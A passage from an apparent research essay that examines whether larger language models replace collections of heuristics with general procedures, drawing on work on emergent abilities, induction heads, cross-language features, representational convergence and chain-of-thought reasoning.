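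Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets 25 percent of tokens right should get a five-token answer right about once in a thousand tries. On a 100-question test, it would score zero about nine times out of ten.

A multiple-choice question counts as right if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, the score on a single question therefore jumps when that probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51. But the average over a whole test jumps only if many questions flip from wrong to right at about the same model size.

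Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on answers with four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When they counted the changes needed to turn each output into the right answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance.

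"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" analyzed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many of the claimed abilities came. Over 92 percent of the claimed cases appeared under two of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. LaMDA, a model family whose outputs were public, showed jumps on some tasks under multiple-choice grading. The jumps disappeared when those tasks were rescored with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

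Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. As networks trained to compress and reconstruct images got larger, their average error fell smoothly, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.

The 92 percent figure describes how researchers scored the claimed abilities. It doesn't mean that 92 percent of the jumps disappear under another metric. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore only the GPT-3 and LaMDA outputs, and they state that language models might still have emergent abilities.

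Still, given their result, a jump in accuracy alone doesn't show that a model has learned a new procedure. A bag of heuristics whose rules become slightly more reliable as the model grows would produce the same jump on long answers.

### Induction heads

The clearest case of a new circuit in language models comes from tracking models through training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If the text so far is P X R T P, where each letter is a token, the circuit predicts X in three steps.

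1. In an early layer, one attention head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of X now carries the information "comes after P".
2. In a later layer, a second head, the induction head, uses the final P to find positions that carry this information. It finds X.
3. The induction head raises the score of X as the next token.

The same steps work for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training. The circuit is therefore a general algorithm for a very simple task, whereas a table of common word pairs would work only for the pairs it contains. The circuit needs at least two layers because the induction head uses the earlier head's output.

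Olsson and colleagues argue that these heads may be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next. They measure it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed about the same. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on geometric average.

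Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change was large enough to leave a small bump in the overall loss curve. Single-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and little in-context learning.

The models' predictions changed as expected. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing the name "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

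### Which evidence is causal

Induction heads may form at the same time as in-context learning improves because the two changes have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may be learning to combine different layers at this point, which would make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible. They also had only 15 checkpoints for their large models, so they could not tell as precisely whether the two changes coincided.

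They therefore changed the design of the network. An attention head finds a position by its key, a set of numbers that acts as a label. In the modified network, each key is a mixture of the token's own key and the previous one,

new key = s × (own key) + (1 − s) × (previous token's key),

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. The label of X then contains information about P from the start, and the early head is no longer necessary. With this change, even one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is good causal evidence that the ability to match earlier tokens brings on the rise, although it leaves open whether large models also use other mechanisms.

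Ablation gives the most direct evidence. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models that also had ordinary neuron layers, removing them clearly reduced in-context learning, but interactions between the two kinds of layer could account for part of the ability. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in their largest models, and they describe their evidence for those models as correlational.

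*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the ablations to somewhat larger models. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial token sequences, and a model with 3 billion parameters kept a little of its ability. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Predicting such sequences is close to the task that defines an induction head, so these results don't show how much of in-context learning on ordinary text depends on these heads.

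Whether a network learns a general circuit also depends on its training data, as it did in the grokking experiments. Barez and colleagues describe experiments on artificial sequences in which transformers learned to use their context only when the data was bursty, with the same items recurring close together, and contained many rare items. With evenly spread data, the networks stored the answers in their weights instead.

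### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

One reply to Schaeffer and colleagues' objection about scores is to look for jumps with metrics that change smoothly. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, comparing models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested their checkpoints on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

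On eight datasets, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, which contained exam questions and math word problems in English and Chinese, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. After that, scores rose gradually rather than jumping, but nobody could have predicted them from the flat part of the curve.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two sets of exam questions. The average probability of the correct option also stayed flat until near the same loss, then began to rise. But the Brier score improved before the threshold.

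They argue that this early improvement is not progress on the task. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.7 and the other three options 0.1 each, whatever the question. If the correct answers are evenly spread over the four options, its average Brier score is 1.02, where lower is better. A model that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75. A model that moves from the first set of probabilities to the second improves its score, but it has learned only to guess more evenly. This could also explain part of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA.

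The threshold is good evidence that the metric alone doesn't create every sudden change. It is weaker evidence of a new circuit, because a question may require several skills. Suppose an exam question requires three independent skills, each of which works a fraction q of the time, and the model guesses evenly among four options when any skill fails. The average probability of the correct answer is then 0.25 + 0.75q³.

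| How often each skill works | Average probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| 30% | 27% |
| 60% | 41% |
| 90% | 80% |

The result is nearly flat at first and then climbs, although all three skills improve steadily and the metric is continuous. Exam questions plausibly work like this. Du and colleagues attribute the threshold to difficulty, since scores on a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format improved from the start.

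Their continuous metrics covered only the exam questions, not the word problems. The value of 2.2 also has no meaning outside their experiment, because loss depends on the training text and how a model splits it into tokens.

### Abrupt changes that the average hides

A smooth curve is no more informative than a jump, because many sudden improvements can add up to a smooth curve, as in the quanta model. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for such sudden improvements without deciding in advance which skills to measure.

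They split the loss in two ways. First, they followed each predicted token separately. But one token can depend on several skills that the network learns at different times, so they also split each token's loss by direction of movement in the space of weights. Between two checkpoints, the contribution of a direction b to the change in a token's loss is approximately

(slope of the loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b).

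If a token's loss has a slope of −2 along a direction and the weights moved 0.05 in that direction, the movement lowered the token's loss by 0.1. The full method, POLCA, adds a correction for curvature. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the overall loss has high curvature, then grouped tokens whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

One test of POLCA used a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions, because the network learned them at different times. It did not separate the sums that needed a carry, which made up at most 51 percent of any group. Grouping with POLCA produced one group that was 97 percent carries.

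One of the main directions also grouped together carries from different digit positions. This suggests that the network improved at carrying in several columns at once, as we would expect if it used one procedure for all of them. But a direction in weight space changes many weights together, so it could also improve several separate carrying rules. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not run ablations to distinguish these possibilities.

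A breakthrough counts as hidden if it begins after the overall loss has levelled off. In the addition network, 35.5 percent of the POLCA groups met this criterion, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. A breakthrough's start is taken to be the point where its curve accelerates most. Even a gentle curve has such a point, so the percentage measures when changes began, not how abrupt they were. The evidence of abruptness is that some of the curves change sharply.

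A three-layer model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, gave similar results. The groups matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. One direction had opposite effects on two patterns, noun phrases that rename the noun before them and similar-looking items in lists, so learning one pattern temporarily made the network worse at the other.

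However, POLCA is poorly suited to finding consolidation. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues discard the tokens whose loss rises over training, which make up almost half of the tokens in the addition task. The disappearance of an old rule would be most visible in these tokens. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and they have applied it only to small models.

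### Chance, hidden abilities and current opinion

A jump in ability between two model sizes may also be partly due to chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that whether a model acquires an ability at a given size can depend on its random starting weights, and that the outcome also varies between training steps. If developers train only one model of each size, an ability may appear to require a larger model even though another run of the smaller one would have acquired it. Other abrupt changes are more regular. Barez and colleagues describe a study of a million tokens over five pretraining runs, in which sudden rises and falls in the loss on individual tokens recurred at consistent points.

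*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly* also reports that patching a few attention heads can produce an ability before the model acquires it naturally. In such cases, the model must already have most of the necessary machinery. Similarly, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning can unlock abilities that smaller models have but cannot otherwise use, according to *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026). An ability may therefore seem absent because the model lacks one small connecting piece, and adding that piece need not replace anything.

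*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found that models learned some tasks gradually over training, even though final scores on those tasks jumped from one model size to the next.

Recent reviews treat the dispute as unresolved. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents emergent abilities as one of the most interesting effects of scaling but notes that their suddenness is contested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains only some reported cases, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in losses on single examples and inside networks. They consider it an open question which jumps in behavior reflect a real change of mechanism.

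That seems right to me as a reading of the evidence on jumps, but it leaves out a distinction that matters more for consolidation.

### Telling a takeover from an addition

A model's score can jump, a circuit can form quickly, and a general circuit can replace older rules. Any of these can happen without the others, and only the last is consolidation. In the five-token example, the score jumps although no circuit has formed. In the modular-addition network, the general circuit had mostly formed before the score on unseen pairs jumped.

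Induction heads form quickly, but the evidence doesn't show that they replace anything. Before they form, a model can already predict words from common word pairs, and the circuits for this seem to remain in use afterward. The worse prediction for "Mrs Potter" shows that the new circuit can outweigh other sources of information, but the model may still use those sources.

To test whether a new circuit has taken over from the old rules, researchers would identify the rules at a checkpoint before the change, locate them at a later checkpoint, and ablate the rules and the circuit separately there. The possible explanations predict different results from these ablations.

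| What happened between the checkpoints | Accuracy without the old rules | Accuracy without the new circuit |
|---|---|---|
| The old rules became more reliable | Collapses | No new circuit to remove |
| A new circuit joined the old rules | Falls, or stays high if the new circuit is enough alone | Returns to roughly its earlier level |
| A new circuit took over | Stays high | Collapses |

Both ablations are necessary. If accuracy stays high after the old rules are removed, those rules may still work as a backup in the intact network, and only removing the new circuit would reveal this. The modular-addition study used restricted loss for the first ablation and excluded loss for the second. For induction heads, the ablations in small models removed only the new circuit, and they measured in-context learning rather than what happened to the older rules.

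The test would be harder to interpret if the new procedure reused parts of the old rules, because removing those parts would damage both. Barez and colleagues describe a possible case, in which some induction heads later become function-vector heads. Function-vector heads represent the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, and they come to dominate learning from such examples. If the copying done by induction heads then stopped affecting the answers, a more general procedure would have replaced a simpler one. But in the OLMo-2 models, copying continued alongside the newer skills.

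## Features shared across languages and across model sizes

A language model that answers the same question in English, French and Chinese might use separate rules for each language or one set for all three. If larger models share more of this work between languages than smaller ones do, they may be replacing language-specific rules with general ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence.

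### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues had Haiku complete a sentence with the opposite of "small" in each of the three languages. They traced its answers with a replacement model, a second network that imitates Haiku but is easier to interpret. It replaces Haiku's neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things, with 30 million features that often respond to a single recognizable thing.

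Haiku reached its answer in much the same way in each language. Features for smallness and opposites together activated features for largeness, while features tracking the prompt's language determined which word for "large" it produced. Of the 27 features in the language-independent groups, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three, so the computation varied more between languages than the 20 shared features suggest.

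When the researchers replaced Haiku's features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in that language. Replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer.

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, but they also changed the French and Chinese answers. They should have had little effect if those languages had their own separate rules, so this is good evidence of sharing, although the synonym features had to be about four times as strong as normal before the answer changed. English still has a special role, because the features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English words.

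The trace has an important gap because the step from "small" to "large" works partly through attention, and the replacement model copies Haiku's attention patterns without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes.

### Overlap in a larger and a smaller model

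To measure sharing more broadly, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics, translated them, and recorded which features were active on each version. For each pair of languages and each layer, they calculated

overlap = (features active on both versions) / (features active on either version).

Anthropic researchers compared the feature overlap between translations of the same paragraph with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, since some features are active on almost any text. Overlap between translations was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either English or French, which use a different script. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that the proportion of shared features in Haiku was more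 than twice that in the smaller model.

A higher proportion doesn't show that any language-specific features have disappeared. The made-up numbers below give two ways it could rise from 20 to 50 percent.

| | Shared features | Features for one language only | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Larger model that adds shared features | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| Larger model that merges 100 pairs of features | 200 | 200 | 50% |

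Only the model in the last row has consolidated. The model in the middle row has accumulated features, as the quanta model would predict.

Feature counts are inconclusive because each language model needs its own replacement model, which may divide concepts more or less finely. If a replacement model represents largeness with one feature for French and another for Chinese, the measured overlap will be too low when both features belong to the same mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat their estimates of generalization as lower bounds. Differences between the two replacement models could also explain some of the gap between Haiku and the smaller model.

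Two models are also too few to establish a trend with size, and their training data may differ too. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models with different proportions of English and found that the mix of languages in the data affects how a model represents them. Shared representations formed even when no language dominated, so they are not just a result of models learning mostly from English.

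### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If larger models find more general ways to represent the world, the representations of separately trained models might become more alike. A representation here is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that this is happening even between models trained on images and models trained on text. The title refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

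The numbers inside two networks can't be compared directly, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network represents similarly. They used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption, using a language model. The alignment score is the average share of these ten neighbors that the two models have in common.

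Language models that were better at predicting text had higher alignment with vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. But the highest alignment between language and vision models was only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbors out of ten. That is well above the roughly 0.1 expected by chance, but most of the neighbors still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

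They suggest three reasons for convergence:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possible solutions.
- If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to be able to express it.
- Training favors simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this preference to be stronger in larger networks.

The last two are close to Furman's argument that a larger network makes a simple program easier to find. But in modular addition, deeper networks were less likely to arrange the numbers in clean circles. Those networks had only one task to learn, so this isn't evidence against the argument from many tasks.

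Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealized case. Suppose a network learns to tell which observations tend to occur close together. With enough data and a suitable network, the similarity it assigns to two observations a and b becomes

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If snow and sleds occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the ratio is 4. A network trained on pictures and one trained on words would both learn this ratio, provided every event has exactly one picture and one description. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them.

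### Later measurements of alignment

Larger models can also look more alike because of how researchers calculate the scores. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that some measures give higher scores to wider networks even when their representations are unrelated. Depth has a similar effect, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

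Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the captions and recalculating the scores, then counting only agreement above what shuffled data usually produced. After the correction, the correlation between alignment and language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the whole arrangement of the inputs, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbor measure. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the distances between inputs.

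Even the agreement on neighbors may be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be any other car, and both models can find it. In a much larger collection, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection was enlarged to 15 million. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data did not show this drop. The score also held steady when the comparison used the nearest 1 percent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, so vision and language models seem to share broad categories but not finer distinctions.

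Koepke and colleagues also found that the rise in alignment with language-model ability levels off for recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to poor captions. Across the 21 language models they tested, the correlation between alignment and scores on a broad exam was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions that people had written for another set of pictures. It was still 0.59 when a language model shortened the detailed captions to about a tenth of their length. These results also come from samples of 1,024 pairs, so they don't answer the objection that the agreement is coarse.

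Alignment was not significantly correlated with scores on math word problems, although Huh and colleagues had found that more aligned models did better on the same test. Herbst and colleagues suggest that alignment reflects knowledge of the world that both pictures and text convey, and that mathematical reasoning depends less on this knowledge. If so, alignment is weak evidence about whether larger models use more general procedures to calculate.

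### The right output from duplicated and tangled parts

The opposing view is that a network can perform better without being better organized internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes the Fractured Entangled Representation hypothesis, according to which ordinary training tends to produce networks with two defects. A representation is fractured if the network has several disconnected copies of what could be one part, and entangled if changing one behavior also changes others that should be independent of it. For example, a network that draws a face might have unrelated parts for the left and right eyes, and adjusting one eye might distort the mouth.

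The evidence comes from networks that generate images. Evolved networks build the images from well-organized parts, while networks trained by gradient descent to produce the same images use duplicated and tangled parts. The evolved networks show that a better-organized solution exists and that gradient descent missed it. But a network that only has to reproduce an image gains little from reusing its parts elsewhere. Huh and colleagues' argument about training on many tasks predicts more pressure towards reuse in a language model.

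Good test scores would not reveal these defects. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes the problem as two networks that give the same outputs but respond differently when someone changes their internal parts. The alignment studies compare representations without changing them, so they can't rule this out.

Lindsey and colleagues changed features inside Haiku, though not to test this hypothesis. Their swaps are evidence that the concept of smallness is not fractured, since the same features represented it in three languages. Arithmetic looks more fractured, because models often fail to use their digit circuit when a problem is written in words. A direct test would be to edit one concept in a large model and check whether every use of it changes while unrelated behavior stays the same.

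### One concept, many rules

A model can share a representation across languages and still use a collection of heuristics to apply it. Haiku, for example, could have a single concept of size for all languages but use one rule to name the opposite of "small", another to judge whether a mouse is smaller than a cat, and a third to decide whether a piano fits in a car.

The swap from "small" to "hot" is evidence of some shared procedure, because the same features for opposites worked on both words. But no calculation turns "hot" into "cold", so the model must have learned many pairs of opposites individually. It may use the same stored list for all three languages. Similarly, Haiku reuses its table of last-digit sums in many contexts.

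Lindsey and colleagues found a more general procedure when they asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But the trace also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step procedure.

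Almost every other prompt they investigated also involved several parallel routes to the answer. Because they studied only the finished model, we can't tell whether the shortcuts mattered more earlier in training. But the presence of these shortcuts shows that a large model can have a general procedure and still keep the narrower rule.

### Written solutions from larger and smaller models

Modern models often write out their reasoning, which provides another way to compare their procedures. *Where Larger Models Excel* (Lin and Huang, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion, on questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. The larger models scored 6.4 and 7.4 percentage points higher on average.

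Lin and Huang gave each model ten attempts at every question. They kept the questions on which the larger model's success rate was at least 60 percentage points higher, which left 115 for Qwen3 and 106 for GPT-OSS, or about 4 percent of the total. Another language model then compared the written solutions and listed the larger model's advantages, which Lin and Huang grouped by meaning.

The main theme was "constraint-guided reasoning". The larger models more often identified conditions an answer must satisfy and used them to rule out possibilities, while the smaller ones relied more on trial and error. Suppose a question asks for a whole number whose square ends in 7. A model could try one number after another, or it could rule out every number at once because squares end only in 0, 1, 4, 5, 6 or 9.

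This looks like a general method replacing guesswork, but the study was set up to find advantages in the larger model. The model comparing the solutions was told which one was correct and asked why that solution had succeeded. Without the same analysis of questions the smaller model answered correctly, we can't tell whether the smaller model lacked the method or just used it less reliably. The written steps may also differ from the internal computation, as they did when Haiku claimed to have carried the 1.

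Lin and Huang argue that the smaller models' failures are systematic, because repeated attempts at a question usually first go wrong at the same stage. But they used only five broad stages, and one of these covers every error in calculating or applying a rule, so ten unrelated arithmetic slips would count as perfectly consistent.

Some advantages were also specific to one subject. In programming, the larger Qwen3 model was better at updating the value of each variable after every step and preserving the exact format of the output. In chemistry, the larger GPT-OSS model was better at combining different descriptions of the same molecule or reaction. These advantages look more like additional or more reliable skills than the effects of a single general method.

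## Chain of thought: a general procedure carried out in writing

When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 without writing out any steps, it combines an estimate of the sum's size with the sum's last digit. A language model can also write out column addition one digit at a time. Written steps like these are called a chain of thought. No circuit inside the model then has to carry out the whole procedure, because the model computes one simple step at a time and the text stores the intermediate results. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so it can repeat a step as often as the problem requires.

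A model could therefore follow a general procedure in its chain of thought even if the network still used a collection of heuristics to carry out each step.

### One rule for strings of any length

The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. A table of answers for every 20-digit string would have 1,048,576 entries, and each extra digit would double its size. The written method needs only a running bit, which starts at 0 and flips whenever the next digit is 1. The steps for 101101 are as follows.

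| Digit read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last bit is 0, so the number of 1s is even. The rule covers only four cases (two digits and two values of the running bit), but it works for a string of any length.

In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on strings of up to 32 digits to write the running bit after each digit. The model learned to produce each bit in three steps.

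1. An attention head in the first layer finds the marker at the end of the input. Its position shows how many bits the network has already written.
2. A head in the second layer uses this count to find the next digit.
3. Neurons in the second layer combine that digit with the last running bit and output the new one.

For strings of a given length, the attention patterns hardly depended on the digits. The first two steps also don't depend on the task. When Cabannes and colleagues trained a network to copy strings, then retrained only its second-layer neurons on parity, it reached 100 percent accuracy. The network had learned a reusable loop, separate from the rule applied at each step. However, it identifies positions by learned labels, and it has no trained labels for the later positions in strings much longer than those it was trained on.

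Small errors add up over a long chain, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' account of emergent abilities. Suppose each update of the running bit is right 99.9 percent of the time and the errors are independent. The final answer is then right 91 percent of the time for 100 digits and 57 percent for 1,000, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A drop in accuracy on longer problems therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks a general procedure.

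### What a fixed number of layers can compute

As with Othello-GPT, a fixed number of layers limits how many operations a transformer can do in sequence before it writes a token. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that written steps extend this limit by an amount that depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n.

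| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute, and some harder problems |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |

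The circuits in the first row include gates that check whether most of their inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help, so short chains may add very little.

The general result is

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n),

where CoT(t) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t intermediate tokens. The left side means that these include every problem that a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a tape, can solve in t steps. In the proof, each token records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To take the next step, the transformer adds up the past moves to find the machine's place on the tape, then looks up the last symbol written there. The right side holds because a computer can simulate a single pass with little memory, so it mainly needs room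 to store the written tokens.

The proofs assume that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows with the logarithm of the length. The constructions also use idealized attention and slightly generalized normalization, although the limits on what transformers can do hold without these. The conclusion that about n steps add power depends on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹, a class that includes simulating finite-state machines. Most researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a similar result by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues for networks of finite precision. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

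Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied the same kind of analysis to arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, using numbers modulo a prime. Modulo 7, for example, a written solution could be

(2 + 3) × 4 − 6 = 5 × 4 − 6 = 6 − 6 = 0,

with one operation fewer each time. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't give the answer directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the expression. With written steps, five layers of constant width are enough, although the weights may need larger values for longer expressions.

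These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find them. The limits apply however a network is trained. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, networks trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60 percent. Networks trained on enough written solutions learned the tasks and also did well on inputs longer than those in training.

### Tasks that one pass cannot do

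A transformer doesn't strictly need written steps for parity, because it can count the 1s in parallel, as in the light-switch example. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies a task for which counting isn't enough. The network receives a list of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60 called A₅, and has to work out their combined effect, which depends on their order. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth can do noticeably better on long random lists than guessing, which is right once in 60 tries.

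He and colleagues trained small transformers to write the running result after every rearrangement, and the networks were always right on lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When the written results were replaced with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, the same as guessing. Networks trained to answer in a single pass, without written steps, could follow only the beginning of a list, up to about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. With four layers, the networks that wrote their steps solved every length tested.

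A network can fail to learn a method that it could represent, as happened with another set of 60 operations. In theory, a network can combine these operations in a single pass, but networks trained without written steps scored 25 percent on lists of 128 operations. They had learned to narrow the answer to four possibilities by counting, and then guessed among those.

Language models also had trouble with the A₅ task when He and colleagues described it as turning an object. The prompt listed the result of every turn from every orientation, so each step was a lookup. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, was right 62 percent of the time with four turns, 29 percent with eight, and at most 7.5 percent with more than eight. If each step had the same chance of error, accuracy would have fallen from 62 percent at four turns to 38 percent at eight and 24 percent at twelve. The model therefore carried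 out the procedure less reliably with more turns.

### Memory and guesswork within the steps

The theory describes what a network could do with written steps, but a language model may carry them out in a less orderly way. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested this with shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns CAT into FDW. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B to decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time.

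GPT-4 got nothing right at most shifts without written steps, but averaged 32 percent accuracy when it wrote them out. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the necessary reasoning but did so unreliably with letters. Three factors affected its accuracy.

- Larger shifts were harder up to 12, then accuracy recovered towards 25. This is what one would expect if each letter takes several internal steps with some chance of error, since moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. GPT-4 sometimes moved the right number of places in the wrong direction.
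- Accuracy peaked at a shift of 13, although this requires the most steps. Internet forums often use this shift to hide spoilers, so it is the most common one in text.
- Probable answers were easier. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70 percent of common words, such as "mariner", but only 26 percent of improbable strings, such as "xcbrouw".

The letters GPT-4 wrote in its steps didn't always match its final answer. The table gives the results for 100 strings of each kind.

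| String and shift | Steps spell the right string | Final answer right | Right steps, wrong answer | Wrong steps, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word, shift 4 | 26 | 53 | 7 | 34 |
| Improbable string, shift 4 | 21 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| Common word, shift 13 | 16 | 70 | 1 | 55 |
| Improbable string, shift 13 | 16 | 26 | 9 | 19 |

GPT-4's steps were no more accurate for the familiar shift of 13 than for a shift of 4, but its final answers were much better. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that the model could also decode the familiar cipher directly, without relying on the steps, and so correct errors in them. A preference for likely words also helped when the answer was a common word, but led to mistakes when it was not. For example, even if the steps correctly gave S, T, A and Z, the model might answer STAY.

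GPT-4 therefore mixed a general procedure with memory and guesswork, much as Haiku used both a two-step lookup and a direct association to get from Dallas to Austin. These models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but the experiment shows that a model's answer can depend on more than the procedure it writes out.

### The dispute over long puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. One of their puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short rule solves it for any number of disks. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy collapsed as the number of disks grew. Giving them the algorithm made little difference.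 As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write shorter chains, although they had room for longer ones.

In a reply, Alex Lawsen argued that the longest solutions didn't fit within the models' output limits and that the models could write a short program that solved the puzzle. He also pointed out that some instances of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution, so the models could not have passed them.

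The objection about length is clearly right for the largest towers. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at ten tokens per move. But ten disks need only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, so an output limit of several tens of thousands of tokens would not by itself explain a failure at that size.

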